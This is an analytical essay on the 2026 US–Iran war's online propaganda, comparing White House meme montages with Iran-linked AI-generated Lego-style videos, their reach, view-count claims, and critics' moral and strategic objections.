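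The group's internet access during the shutdown may be better evidence of its relationship with the government. Mr Explosive said he could reach the BBC through "journalist internet" that the government grants. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, quotes Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS, who argues that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such films is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". The government could stop the films by withdrawing that access, regardless of who thinks them up.

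On 30 November the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN shared an interview in which one of the creators again denied that the government ran the group. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports that he named music sales and licensing as sources of income. He also claimed that a member of the US military gives the group part of his monthly pay. He is the only source for this last claim, and the group has a motive to spread it.

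By mid-April YouTube had deleted the group's channel. The spokesperson told Al Jazeera that YouTube had cited the promotion of violence, and objected that Lego-like animations are not violent. That is a weak defence of films about missile attacks, and it became weaker in July, when new videos depicted threats to the American activist Laura Loomer and other pro-Israel figures, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer*. Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to "suppress the truth", although the Iranian government was keeping most of its own citizens off the global internet. The ban had limited effect because new accounts appeared about as fast as platforms closed the old ones, the BBC found.

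### "One Vengeance for All"

The group released this film on 29 March. It opens with a Native American chief riding across a barren, moonlit landscape. It then quickly shows other victims of the United States, including Black Americans in chains and survivors of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees.

The music speeds up, and Iranian soldiers stick banners on missiles. One reads "For the stolen Blacks" and the next "For the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". Another commemorates Iran Air flight 655, the airliner that American missiles brought down in 1988 with 290 people on board. Others are for Rachel Corrie, an American activist whom an Israeli bulldozer killed in Gaza in 2003, for victims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and for the "children of Epstein island". The missiles take off, giant statues of Trump and Netanyahu collapse, and the title appears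 in capitals.

Most of the people on the banners have no connection with Iran, and nobody asked them or their descendants whether they wanted Iranian missiles fired in their name. The banners also omit the thousands of Iranians who died when their own government crushed the protests that preceded the war. The BBC cites a count of at least 7,000 from the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency. Mr Explosive dismissed the protests as a coup that Trump had funded.

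The Iranian film and the White House montage both present missiles as justice, and both invoke the anger of people who had nothing to do with this war, whether William Wallace or the dead of Hiroshima. However, the Iranian film names real victims, who are absent from the montage.

Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, did respond to a similar AI-generated video shared by the Russian broadcaster RT. The video moves from a Native American to a boy in Hiroshima and a schoolgirl in Minab. Rogers called its ideology "resentment-driven" and obsessed with cathartic violence. 404 Media found this an odd complaint from an administration it considered very fond of revenge.

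### How the films differ from the montage

Emerson Brooking, who found no story in the White House supercuts, told the Reuters Institute that the Lego videos were the real innovation of the war. They run for several minutes, and their story emerges only "if you sit through them". Marc Owen Jones, who researches media analytics at Northwestern University in Qatar, drew the same contrast in comments to Al Jazeera, describing American propaganda as "explosions with Hollywood films cut through them".

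"One Vengeance for All" is closer to a list than a story, but the order of its scenes matters because it presents the missiles as retaliation for the wrongs shown before them. An editor could reorder most of the clips in the White House montage without changing its meaning. Apart from the word "justice" in the caption, the montage gives no reason for the strikes.

The tools partly explain the difference. The White House editors had to use what actors had already filmed, whereas an AI animator can put the enemy's leader in any scene. In the group's "L.O.S.E.R." film, Trump stands on a chessboard wearing a crown, surrounded by soldiers, while a rapper tells him "you're the only one to blame". He sweats, Netanyahu thumps his fists, and the word "loser" rises from smoking ash. Trump often calls his opponents losers, "so we flipped it," the spokesperson told Al Jazeera.

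AI also makes the work faster. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that a few years ago such content would have taken "a minimum of weeks". The BBC reports that one film about the April ceasefire came out before any official announcement.

Researchers disagree about how much of the films' wit comes from AI. Emma Briant, an expert on propaganda at the University of Notre Dame, argues that countries like Iran used to lack the expertise to speak to Western audiences, and that models trained on Western data now supply the humour and references. Alimardani credits Iranian institutions that already knew the American public well. Both could be right, but a person would still have had to identify Epstein as Trump's sorest point.

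Linvill thinks the American and Iranian videos differ most in their audience. He told RTÉ that the White House posts appeal to the "same US-based demographic" that Trump's team has courted for years, much like a continued domestic campaign. He said Iran is fighting "a global war". Kelsey Atherton compared the White House videos to "group-chat in-jokes aimed at keeping cohesion". The White House's stated aim of reaching younger people is compatible with appealing to existing supporters, since many of them are young.

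The Iranian films address more than one audience. References to Hiroshima and Vietnam suit a worldwide audience, and another Explosive Media film promised the Lebanese that the Revolutionary Guard would not abandon them. But many of the films are about American politics. They show Trump's followers in brick-red hats and accuse him of breaking his promise to stay out of new wars. Narges Bajoghli told To Vima that the Iranians were using conversations "already happening on both the left and right". Iran was therefore competing for some of the same voters the White House was trying to keep.

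The White House displays force, while Iran mostly mocks Trump. Jones thinks mockery suits Iran because Iran can't win militarily and needs public opinion to press the United States to stop. Brandt used to direct the American intelligence centre that deals with foreign influence. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, Brandt argues that trolling rewards underdogs, which the United States can't credibly claim to be, and that "you can't fact-check a joke".

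The films also make some claims that can be checked. One shows Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American jet, but US officials said special forces had rescued him on 4 April. Mr Explosive told the BBC that perhaps there had been no lost pilot and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. An American TikTok influencer then repeated the uranium story and called the Lego videos "shockingly accurate".

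The films also boast, showing Iranian missiles flattening power stations, airports and industrial sites in the Gulf, most of which had sustained only limited damage by April, according to the BBC. With "Flawless Victory", the White House instead understated the damage Iran had done. In November the American broadcaster CBS reported that Iran had hit at least 31 US military and diplomatic sites in eight countries and had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings (Neal, 2026, *Trump Posts Bizarre Troop Video After Shocking Revelation*). CBS also reported that the Pentagon had not disclosed much of this damage.

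### Counting the views

Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war*, measured Iran's official reach on X for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They took an existing list of roughly 150 accounts belonging to Iranian diplomats and officials and compared the first 50 days of the war, up to 18 April, with the 50 days before it. Views rose from 55 million to 896 million and likes from about 660,000 to 22 million.

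The accounts also posted almost four times as often, about 40,000 times instead of 10,500. Average views per post rose from roughly 5,000 to 22,000, a large increase but much smaller than the increase in the totals. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone can't explain the gains. They may be right, but they didn't compare Iran with another country whose diplomats were suddenly in the news.

Their share counts look odd. The accounts supposedly received 76 million shares, more than three times their likes, yet the most-liked post had 216,000 likes and the most-shared only 46,000 shares. The software may have counted shares of other people's posts that the accounts had reposted. The view and like counts are safer to use.

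ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) supports the finding about activity with a narrower list. By ASL19's count, 98 embassy and consulate accounts posted more than 42,600 times between 28 February and 10 May, over four times the earlier daily rate. The European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight warns that many accounts posting as Iranian embassies are unverified or carry a blue badge that anyone can buy, though Iran's foreign ministry has a web page that helps with checking them.

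Accounts with no proven tie to Iran drew more views. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) identified two coordinated networks on X, with 23 and 18 accounts, that together gained more than 1.1 billion views in the war's first month. Many of those views were for false or AI-generated war scenes, but the larger network's most-viewed post was a list of countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts found the first accounts in X's recommended feed and traced the others through their reposts, name changes and locations. At least 80 percent of each network's reposts came from within the network.

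ISD had no further evidence that a state backed either network and could not tell whether the motive was ideology or money. Other organisations have repeated its figure of a billion views with less caution. *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the figure in its account of Iran's campaign and attributes the reach to "deliberate infrastructure". RRM Canada credits ISD with an estimate of over a billion views for Iran's "AI-driven operations", probably the same figure.

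For *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, CSIS also did its own research on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, and found 19 accounts spreading Iranian disinformation across 15 communities of users. The researchers used an AI model to help classify the posts. Posts that played on American grievances, such as the cost of the war or a corrupt elite, drew more engagement than battlefield boasts or attacks on Israel. This gives some support to the idea that ridicule of Trump served Iran better than its own displays of force.

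The evidence of state control is stronger for another group of accounts. Myers, Hsu and Thompson report in *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* that Clemson researchers found at least 62 accounts that the Revolutionary Guard ran under false identities, including accounts of supposed Spanish speakers in Texas and English speakers in Scotland.

### Whether Iran "won"

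By late March, Linvill was telling Myers and colleagues that the Iranians were "winning the propaganda war". In April, Al Jazeera went further, declaring in a headline that the Lego videos had won the "narrative war against Trump". RRM Canada points out that the Lego operation itself promotes this claim, so journalists who repeat it are also spreading Explosive Media's message.

View counts don't establish it. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users saw the group's videos in March, but elsewhere in its study it calls this figure "total views". If it means views, the number of people was probably smaller. RRM Canada also considers a figure of 200 million users likely, because platforms kept removing videos. The White House's *Call of Duty* video and the montage had together passed 120 million views on X by 19 March. The comparison is rough, because RRM Canada's breakdown by platform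 covers TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube but not X. "One Vengeance for All" had almost 150,000 views on X when Al Jazeera wrote about it, compared with 64 million for the montage.

The White House could plausibly claim to have won on views. People who think Iran won are usually judging something else, such as how funny the films are or how willingly strangers share them. Only about 4 million of the 83 million views RRM Canada reported came from accounts in Russia or Iran, which suggests the films spread well beyond the state media that first promoted them. Sharing a film takes more effort than scrolling past it, but someone can share it because it is catchy or because they already hated the war, which RTÉ notes was unpopular before the films found their audience.

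Sikora and Bodnar conclude that the new style has helped people online forget or ignore Iran's human rights abuses, and call this rebranding arguably Iran's most notable win, but their counts don't measure what people think of Iran. Brandt and McNeil are more cautious. Brandt notes that reach is "not necessarily an indication of persuasiveness", and McNeil writes that the memes' influence is unclear. The films persuaded, or at least supplied material to, the TikTok influencer who believed the uranium story, but nobody has shown how many other people they influenced.

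### The blackout at home

Few Iranians could watch these videos on Western platforms. Access to the global internet fell to about 1 per cent of its pre-war level soon after the first strikes, SBS (2026) reports, and the government had already shut it down for 20 days during the January protests. By 5 April the wartime blackout was the longest nationwide shutdown on record. The government partly restored access in late May, after 88 days, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88 day blackout* (2026). ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found on 5 June that connections were still extremely slow and many apps restricted.

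The Iranian government did not let its people see the films on the platforms where foreigners watched them, which suggests it did not expect them to enjoy the joke. It did use similar material at home under its own control. On 29 April, a state-run religious rally in Tehran showed an animation with an effigy of Trump and the coffins of American soldiers. Explosive Media also kept making Persian videos for Telegram.

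### What the White House and Trump posted after March

By mid-April Iranian accounts were responding to Trump's own words and pictures rather than to the White House's supercuts. When he demanded with an expletive that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, its embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." After he posted an AI-generated picture of himself looking like Jesus, the embassy in Tajikistan shared a video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. It reached 24.1 million views, the most for any embassy post in Sikora and Bodnar's study. An Iranian embassy also shared a popular video by a German creator in which Trump sings about a blockade to the tune of "Voyage, voyage".

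The White House dismissed Iran's propaganda as having "no basis in reality" and kept posting for its own followers. In late May or early June it released a six-second clip aimed at people who were "chirping" about Trump's handling of the war. The Daily Beast's *White House Sends Desperate Message to Critics in Weird Trump Video* says the clip shows an AI-generated White House with birdsong, then Trump with a finger to his lips. *Jake Tapper, Others Pile On Humiliating Trump Community Note* (Leeman, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "NO MERCY" on X in June and was corrected in a community note, a comment that X users write and rate.

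The tone had not softened by July, but when the United States struck Iran again that month, Trump posted different material: several videos of the explosions, on his own network, Truth Social. Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* quotes Roger Stahl, who thought the president was "shooting from the hip" instead of following a public relations plan. Anna Kelly answered that Trump would "never apologize for honoring the incredible talent of our warfighters". Axios also mentioned the administration's videos with film, game and sports clips, but its examples were already known from March. The White House may have made new ones that attracted less attention.

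AI became more prominent in the posts about the war. By the end of August Trump had shared an AI-generated video of an aircraft bombing an industrial site, captioned "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens". It appeared hours after American strikes on a different island, Larak, and the White House had not explained it by the next morning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump posts video of ‘Kharg Island being blown to smithereens’*. Unlike the montage, which seems to have used real strikes, this video showed an invented one, as many pro-Iranian accounts had done since the war began.

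On 15 November Trump posted another AI-generated video, of Air Force troops praying beside two transport planes. Someone had first uploaded it to TikTok in April, labelled as computer-generated. Trump added a screenshot of a prayer for the troops' protection. He posted the video less than an hour after CBS broadcast its report on the damage to American bases. By then at least 23 American service members had died in the war and more than 800 had been wounded.

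## How commentators judged a government using this style

The White House refused to apologise for its war videos, and its spokespeople defended them in much the same way from March to July. Critics shared the slogan "war is not a game" but used it for different complaints. Some made moral claims, while others made predictions that evidence could test, about how the videos would affect viewers, allies or soldiers.

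### The White House's defence

In mid-March, White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly gave Axios the administration's fullest response to the criticism. She said the press wanted an apology for the military's "incredible success", but the White House would keep showing the destruction of Iran's missiles and factories. "No one is mocking our soldiers," she added. Another spokeswoman, Olivia Wales, said Trump "grieves for our fallen heroes", according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald as *In Trump's war messaging, veterans see something new — and disturbing*.

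A reasonable argument for this style is that people who pay for a war have an interest in knowing whether the weapons work, and many young people will never watch a Pentagon briefing. Malcolm Davis, a 21-year-old student in Georgia who campaigned for Trump in 2024, told the Post that the memes were effective because they showed "how strong and powerful America is on the world stage". He understood why some people found them tasteless, "but it is what it is".

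Other defenders were just as brief. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, sympathetically described the clips as "designed to stir up pride and confidence" in the military. Stephen L. Miller's reply to Ben Stiller was about the plot of *Tropic Thunder*. Kevin Sorbo said only that whoever made the montage should get a raise.

Adam Kinzinger (2026), a critic of the videos, made a better argument for them in *War Is Not a Meme*. He wrote that military units make hype videos too, and that infantry units watch them before missions to build morale. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and a pilot, knows the custom. The style is therefore familiar to the people the White House says it is honouring.

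But Kinzinger thinks the job of civilian leaders is to weigh the consequences of a fight. "The White House is not a squadron ready room," he wrote. This seems right, because a pilot watching a hype video already has orders to fly, while the public still has to judge whether the war should continue.

Officials also said the videos worked. NBC News' *The White House compares deadly conflict to video games and movies* reports that press secretary Karoline Leavitt called the media strategy "highly successful" and claimed more than 2 billion impressions in a few days. Anonymous officials told Politico there were more than 3 billion in four days, and one said this "blows away anything we've ever done in the second term", according to Newswav. Another told Politico, "We're over here just grinding away on banger memes, dude," according to The Daily Beast.

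Three billion is about 47 times the montage's view count on X after two weeks. The total must cover many posts on several platforms, and may include other people's reposts. Steven Cheung made a stronger claim about the videos' effect. Mediaite's *Trump White House Thanks MS NOW for Amplifying Its Iran War Videos* quotes him thanking the news channel MS NOW for playing them and "showing it's having a positive effect on polling and messaging". But Cheung had also said that complaints from singers drove up the views. If many of the views come from angry people, the total can't show that the public approves.

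The videos probably reached some people who ignore briefings. Nicholas Cull, the historian of propaganda who assessed Trump's 2018 trailer for Kim Jong Un, said in Vox's *When war becomes a meme* (2026) that they looked as if young men had made them "for young men", with references other people wouldn't get. He thought Trump had no interest in people who weren't going to vote for him. J Oliver Conroy of The Guardian, quoted by The Week, similarly thought the campaign was meant to win future votes from right-wing young men who spend a lot of time online.

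An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) argued that the montage's heroes teach boys to prove their strength by crushing enemies and to see restraint as weakness. The films may have taught them this long before the White House used the clips, but a government's approval could reinforce the lesson.

### Treating real deaths as entertainment

Cardinal Blase Cupich (2026), the archbishop of Chicago, objected on moral grounds in *A Call to Conscience*, a statement of 8 March that quotes the montage's caption. He wrote that a hit is a grieving family, not "putting points on the board", and that the government was using the suffering of Iranians as a "backdrop for our own entertainment". On this view, the video wrongs the dead and their families whether or not it changes anyone's opinion, so evidence about its effects could not refute his objection.

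Cupich also predicted that people who are thrilled by explosions would become addicted to them and stop noticing the harm war does. He blamed others besides the White House for this, giving the example of Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on events. Its users had bet $55 million on the removal of Iran's Supreme Leader, and it paid a $2.2 million settlement after some of them objected to how it handled his killing.

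Democrats in Congress objected on moral grounds. Don Beyer of Virginia wrote, "Real people are dying, including innocent children and American soldiers," according to the Washington Examiner. Ted Lieu of California, an Air Force veteran, answered the White House with a photograph of a dignified transfer, the ceremony in which troops carry home the remains of the dead. Senator Raphael Warnock wrote that war "is not a joke", according to *The White House's 'memeification' of war with Iran sparks scrutiny* (2026), a report in The Hill that also quotes Lieu.

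Kelly's assurance that nobody was mocking American soldiers answers only part of this criticism, because Cupich and Beyer were also talking about Iranians. It also didn't satisfy some people with close ties to the military. Joe Buccino, a retired colonel and former spokesman for US Central Command, told the Post that the videos disgusted him and that he found them "almost obscene relative to the actual violence". John Vick, who runs the conservative group Concerned Veterans for America, thought the military's success deserved celebration but making light of war undermined the sacrifice of the dead.

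The Post also found a Trump supporter who had joined the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and was later pardoned. He asked why the White House was posting "cringe memes" after a strike on a school full of children.

Reactions among military families varied. Karen Meredith, an anti-war activist whose son died in Iraq, said seeing the posts every day was "like a thousand cuts". Bonnie Carroll, who founded a charity for bereaved military families, said the war itself revived the families' grief but that they "kind of rise above all that chatter". Karee White, an Army veteran with seven children who have served, said she had seen only a little of the videos and would find them disturbing if people took the war for a game.

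The White House posted its *Wii Sports* video on 12 March, the day six American service members died when an Air Force refuelling plane crashed. The staff may not have known about the crash, so the timing doesn't prove indifference. But an office that jokes about a war almost daily will sooner or later do so on a day when American troops die.

A defender could say that the government mourned elsewhere. Coster and Reid reported that General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, named fallen soldiers and spoke of his "profound sadness and gratitude". Central Command posted mostly raw thermal-camera footage, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump team under fire for gamifying war* (2026), which retells an earlier Post report. People often grieve and celebrate during the same war, so the cheering doesn't make the mourning insincere.

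What the White House celebrates in the videos matters more. Scott Simon, an NPR presenter who has reported from ten wars, wrote in Michigan Public's *White House 'gamifying' Iran war updates* (2026) that he had heard American troops celebrate succeeding and surviving, but had never heard one rejoice over the death of an enemy soldier or a civilian. Kelly would presumably answer that the White House was celebrating the destruction of missiles.

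That answer fits much of the footage, which was filmed from too far away to show people, but may not fit all of it. According to The Express Tribune, the *Grand Theft Auto* video put the word "WASTED" over footage of trucks "and people engulfed in flames". ABC News mentioned only what looked like a box truck. If the newspaper's description is accurate, Roger Stahl was wrong to say that the strike videos contain no human beings, and the White House made a joke of deaths that viewers could see.

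In a USA Today interview reprinted in Bangor Daily News (2026), Arienne Ferchaud of Florida State University said that the memes people make for themselves show how a society feels about a crisis, while a government's memes show only what people in power want others to feel. This distinction is useful because it allows for the black humour of soldiers and frightened civilians without excusing the White House.

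*The Children's Iran War*, in The American Conservative, took a similar view from the right. It opposed the war, but argued for a sober tone because even a just war involves horrific mistakes. It pointed out that *Top Gun* would not be a beloved film if Tom Cruise had wiped out a school. A supporter of the war could accept this argument in full.

Two experts have described how they expect such material to affect people, but neither cited an experiment with these videos, so their claims need evidence. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, told USA Today that humour "lowers defenses" and suspends critical analysis, and that familiar characters can overpower new information. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told Axios in July that posts of distant explosions desensitise both the people who publish them and the people who watch them.

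Researchers could run an experiment that shows some people the montage, others the same strikes without the film clips, and a control group neither. They could then ask participants how many people the strikes had killed and how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. The version without film clips is essential because distant footage may numb viewers on its own.

### Showing how without saying why

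James Glassman, who ran public diplomacy at the State Department under George W. Bush, told Coster and Reid that the government should be explaining to Iranians "why you are bombing their country, not how we are blowing stuff up". To him, the videos looked like an effort to sell the war after it had started "by making it cool".

Kristopher Purcell, who worked in Bush's communications office before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, compared the two wars. The Bush administration spent months gathering allies and making its case at the United Nations and in Congress. Purcell told Landers that in 2026 there was "really no warning, no public discussion, no public debate". He told Coster and Reid that sending out videos afterwards to justify a war was "an insane way to do things".

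The White House could reply that it did give reasons for the war, since officials explained it at briefings and the caption of the *Grand Theft Auto* post listed three aims. It could add that 42 seconds is too short to make a full case for war. Glassman's advice was also hard to carry out because most Iranians were offline.

This reply doesn't answer Kinzinger's version of the objection, because he thought the memes were "only part of the problem". The bigger problem, in his view, was that the administration kept changing its reasons for attacking Iran, from regime change one day to retaliation for an alleged plot to assassinate Trump the next. A Trump supporter who appeared with him on CNN said the aim was to weaken Iran's navy and missile forces. "If that's the mission, fine," Kinzinger wrote, but he didn't think the administration had stuck to it.

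The comparison with 2003 is also less flattering to Bush than Purcell suggests. His administration justified invading Iraq mainly by claiming that it had a stock of banned weapons, which inspectors never found. The New Republic's *White House*, a scathing article about the videos, says that officials used to justify wars with "ho-hum lies about WMDs" (weapons of mass destruction). A sober case can mislead people as badly as a montage, and perhaps more so, because they are more likely to take it seriously.

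Yet people could check Bush's claim, and it damaged him when it turned out to be false. The montage gives no reason for the war except the word "justice", so people have no such claim to check. The best argument for demanding an explanation is that people who know what a war is for can tell whether it is working and when it ought to end.

The American Conservative added that the videos give a false idea of how wars are won. It said Trump and Hegseth seemed to have watched too many films in which "righteous violence delivers total victory". It argued that Iran had spent decades protecting itself against regime change and would not surrender at the first cruise missile strikes. This prediction held up well. In July, more than four months into the war, Trump declared a temporary ceasefire "over" and American forces struck Iran again, Axios reported. These events show that the films were a poor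 guide to the war, though not that anyone in the White House believed them.

### Distraction from the costs

Roger Stahl told Landers that the war was causing trouble with shipping, the economy and petrol prices, and killing troops and civilians. He said the administration "would not like to talk about any of these". He thought getting journalists and the public to argue about an unusual messaging campaign might be the best way to change the subject.

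This claim is about motive as well as effect. Some evidence supports the motive, since Cheung publicly welcomed outrage and thanked news channels for their coverage. The timing of some posts also looks suspicious. On 8 March the Post and other outlets reported on footage of a Tomahawk hitting close to the school in Minab. The next day the White House posted a missile video set to "Here Comes the Boom" by the rapper Nelly.

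But the White House was posting such videos several times a week and bad news about the war arrived nearly every day, so some posts would have closely followed bad news whatever the editors intended. By July Stahl himself saw no public relations plan behind Trump's posts, though he told Axios that displays of military power have historically been a winning way to suppress second thoughts about a war. A government can use them for that purpose without planning to distract from any particular story.

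Outrage over the videos often drew attention to the harm done by the war. Cupich used the montage to talk about dead schoolchildren, Lieu used the videos to show a coffin, and Tammy Duckworth used "Flawless Victory" to remind people of six dead soldiers. Axios ended its article on the videos by mentioning brain injuries, the school and the toxic smoke over Tehran. Readers who would have skipped a casualty report may have learned of the casualties from coverage of the SpongeBob clip.

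IBTimes UK cited research in support of the opposite view, under a headline about propaganda that draws billions of impressions while "Real War Reporting Gets Buried". But propaganda can spread widely while war reporting gets little attention without one causing the other. A better test would compare how much news organisations published about casualties and oil prices on days with and without a new White House video. Distraction is a plausible motive for the videos, but until someone makes this comparison, their effect on coverage is unproven.

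### The cost to American soft power

*The White House 'slopaganda' machine is a direct hit*, in The Irish Times, called the montage a "self-sabotaging inversion of soft power". Soft power, an idea the Harvard professor Joseph Nye developed in the late 1980s, is a country's ability to get what it wants because others find its culture and values attractive.

The column mainly argued that American films used to make the country attractive abroad, and that the White House was now using them to help destroy that attraction. The argument depends on foreigners being able to enjoy *Iron Man* without thinking about American bombs, which is harder once the American government has shown the two together.

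The column acknowledges that Hollywood has a long history of "merry collusion" with the US military, and describes *Top Gun: Maverick* as a recruitment tool for the navy. Foreign audiences have watched such films for decades and presumably noticed the military's role in them. The montage was a cruder display of this existing connection.

Iran's videos complicate the argument further because they also drew on American popular culture. The propaganda scholar Nancy Snow told AP, in a report carried by Fortune, that the Iranians were "using popular culture against the No. 1 pop culture country". Brandt, writing for the think tank CFR, describes Iran's memes as designed to undercut American soft power abroad. But a joke based on a Pixar film only works because people outside America know and like Pixar films. The appeal of American culture had evidently survived, even if it no longer helped the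 American government.

Cull thought China gained most from the videos, because it could look like "the adults in the diplomatic room just by doing nothing". China did comment through its state media, however. In June *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article in the newspaper Global Times, reviewed the American and Iranian videos together as part of a "social media farce". It wrongly described the White House's videos as AI-generated, quoted Karee White's misgivings, and called Explosive Media's animations "highly imaginative". The article shows that Chinese state media found the videos useful, but not that readers in other countries came to prefer China.

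There is little evidence that this style harmed the American government. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged American messaging weaker than Iran's, but this is an expert assessment, not a measure of foreign opinion. Japan's official protests over the use of its games and anime are better evidence because Japan is a close ally. However, The Daily Beast reported that when European leaders refused to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, cited the lack of a clear American strategy. This supports Glassman's complaint more than it supports the Irish Times column.

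In January 2026, before the war, the consultancy Brand Finance ranked the United States first for soft power but found that the country was also declining fastest. The column quotes the former ambassador Samantha Power on "soft-power suicide", but she was talking about the closure of the American aid agency. A further fall in the next ranking would be consistent with the column's argument, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was the montage, the war, the aid cuts or something else Trump did that year.

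### Whether game-like rhetoric leads to more civilian harm

Sam Dubberley, who directs investigations into technology and rights at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that "war doesn't seem real" when governments use memes, video games or Lego films. He said the rhetoric can then escalate, which "could lead to more conflict and more civilian harm". His warning also applies to Iran because it covers the Lego videos.

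This style could do harm in at least two ways. Voters might tolerate wars they would otherwise oppose, or people who choose targets and fire weapons might take less care. Joey Coon, a National Guard member who served in Iraq, worried about voters. "If war is a game, then it's pretty easy to press start," he told the Post.

Karee White's husband, Jim, also an Army veteran, explained the same danger differently. He told Landers that so few Americans had died that the country might feel it could "go a little bit further than you probably should". If he is right, low casualties could make a war easy to continue even without White House jokes about it. An experiment on viewers' tolerance of civilian deaths could test Coon's worry, but it would not show how a commander behaves.

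The strike on the school in Minab happened three days before the first of the war videos appeared, so none of them could have contributed to it. The best explanation for the strike involves an old target list and too few staff assigned to protect civilians. For anyone who wants to reduce civilian harm, those problems are probably a higher priority than the videos.

But the staff cuts and the videos may have a common source in Hegseth. He made the cuts, and the Washington Examiner connected the videos to his talk of a "warrior ethos". He also used the phrase "no quarter", which traditionally means killing enemies who try to surrender. According to The Daily Beast, legal experts and Senator Mark Kelly said the phrase veered into talk of a war crime. A critic quoted in an Irish Times article (2026) on the officials' rhetoric saw "zero deference to humanitarian law".

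Words like these from the man in charge of the armed forces are more likely to affect how troops behave than a clip of an animated lizard. If so, the videos would reflect an attitude that endangers civilians but add only a little to the danger themselves. Dubberley called his view a "great fear" rather than a finding, which fairly reflects the evidence.

### Earlier wars and what was new

Cull says war propaganda traditionally has three aims: to rally a country's own people, to win over allies and to demoralise the enemy. Past presidents often pursued the first two by describing a better world. Woodrow Wilson promised during the First World War to make the world safe for democracy, Franklin Roosevelt spoke of four freedoms before America entered the Second, and George H. W. Bush spoke of a new international order before the 1991 war with Iraq. The montage describes no future and contains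 nothing that would appeal to an ally. Its aims are to rally some Americans and perhaps to frighten Iran's leaders.

Clean pictures of bombing were not new. Susan Carruthers, a historian at the University of Warwick, told Axios that the 1991 war created the illusion of a "bloodless clinical endeavor". She thinks the difference now is the "gleefulness" about killing. That is broadly true. There were jokes in 1991 too, but the one General Norman Schwarzkopf made at a televised briefing was about a man who survived. He showed a vehicle crossing a bridge just before an American bomb hit it and introduced the driver as "the luckiest man in Iraq", and reporters laughed.

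Cull told The Hill that war "has not been celebrated" at the highest levels of American politics. This goes too far. In May 2003 George W. Bush landed on an aircraft carrier in a flight suit and spoke under a banner reading "Mission Accomplished". Many people thought of *Top Gun* then as well, and as the war went on for years, the boast looked as premature as "Flawless Victory". But Bush was welcoming home a crew and spoke about the Americans who had died, and he didn't set individual air strikes to music.

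Pop songs about bombing Iran also predate the montage. Cull recalls that in 1980, during the hostage crisis, Vince Vance & the Valiants turned "Barbara Ann", a song the Beach Boys had made famous, into "Bomb Iran". In 2025 the White House used the parody in a video celebrating the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

Other governments had already turned real strikes into online entertainment. In November 2012 the Israeli military posted video of the air strike that killed the Hamas commander Ahmed Jabari, along with a red poster of his face marked "Eliminated". Its blog also ran a game that gave visitors points and badges for sharing its posts. In August 2022, after explosions at a Russian air base in Crimea, Ukraine's defence ministry taunted Russian holidaymakers with a video set to Bananarama's "Cruel Summer".

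The Ukrainian video is the closest precedent for the White House's style because it combines a real war, a pop song and a joke at the enemy's expense. But Ukraine was fighting an invasion on its own territory and needed foreigners to believe it could win. The Reuters Institute notes that Ukrainian memes tended to be about defiance and Russian embarrassment, which is closer to how Iran presented itself in 2026. Emerson Brooking told the Institute that the American and Iranian videos both belong to a generation of war propaganda that took shape after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023.

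Axios called the packaging of live combat as social media content a first for the United States, which is right only if the claim covers Trump's second term as a whole, because his administration had already posted videos of strikes on boats and the "Bomb Iran" video. The posts of March 2026 added famous fictional characters and made-up scores, and the White House published them while the fighting continued and American troops were dying.

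## Whether the videos won support for the war

Officials cited impressions as evidence that the war videos worked. In a statement to NBC News, Karoline Leavitt said the videos had received more than 2 billion impressions in a few days, and an official quoted by Newswav later gave a figure of more than 3 billion in four days. Leavitt said that people were talking about the success of the war, "and that's exactly the point". Neither the impressions nor the talk shows whether the videos made anyone support the war.

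### What 3 billion impressions could mean

The two totals don't necessarily show growth. As quoted, neither official gave the dates, the platforms or a list of posts, so both figures could cover some of the same days. The totals must also include much more than the roughly dozen videos NBC News counted that mixed entertainment with the war. To reach 2 billion impressions, those videos would have had to average about 167 million each, more than two and a half times the montage's count on X.

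The White House had many other posts it could have counted. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside the White House's Meme Strategy to Sell the Iran War* analysed more than 100 videos posted on the White House's TikTok and X accounts since the war began, and found that the strategy drew many views and a backlash. Pulse's *How the White House Is Turning the Iran War Into Viral Videos*, which summarises that review, says that many of the clips were about Iran, which implies that some were not. Spread over 100 posts, 3 billion impressions would average a believable 30 million each, although the Journal's posts cover more than four days.

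Even if the 3 billion figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how many people saw the videos or whether they liked them. If the videos appeared on each viewer's screen ten times in four days, the audience was 300 million people, close to the whole American population. If they appeared 100 times, or 25 times a day for someone who scrolls for hours, the audience was 30 million. If 20 million of those people hated the videos, the total would still be 3 billion, and might even be higher, because every angry repost puts a video in front of more people.

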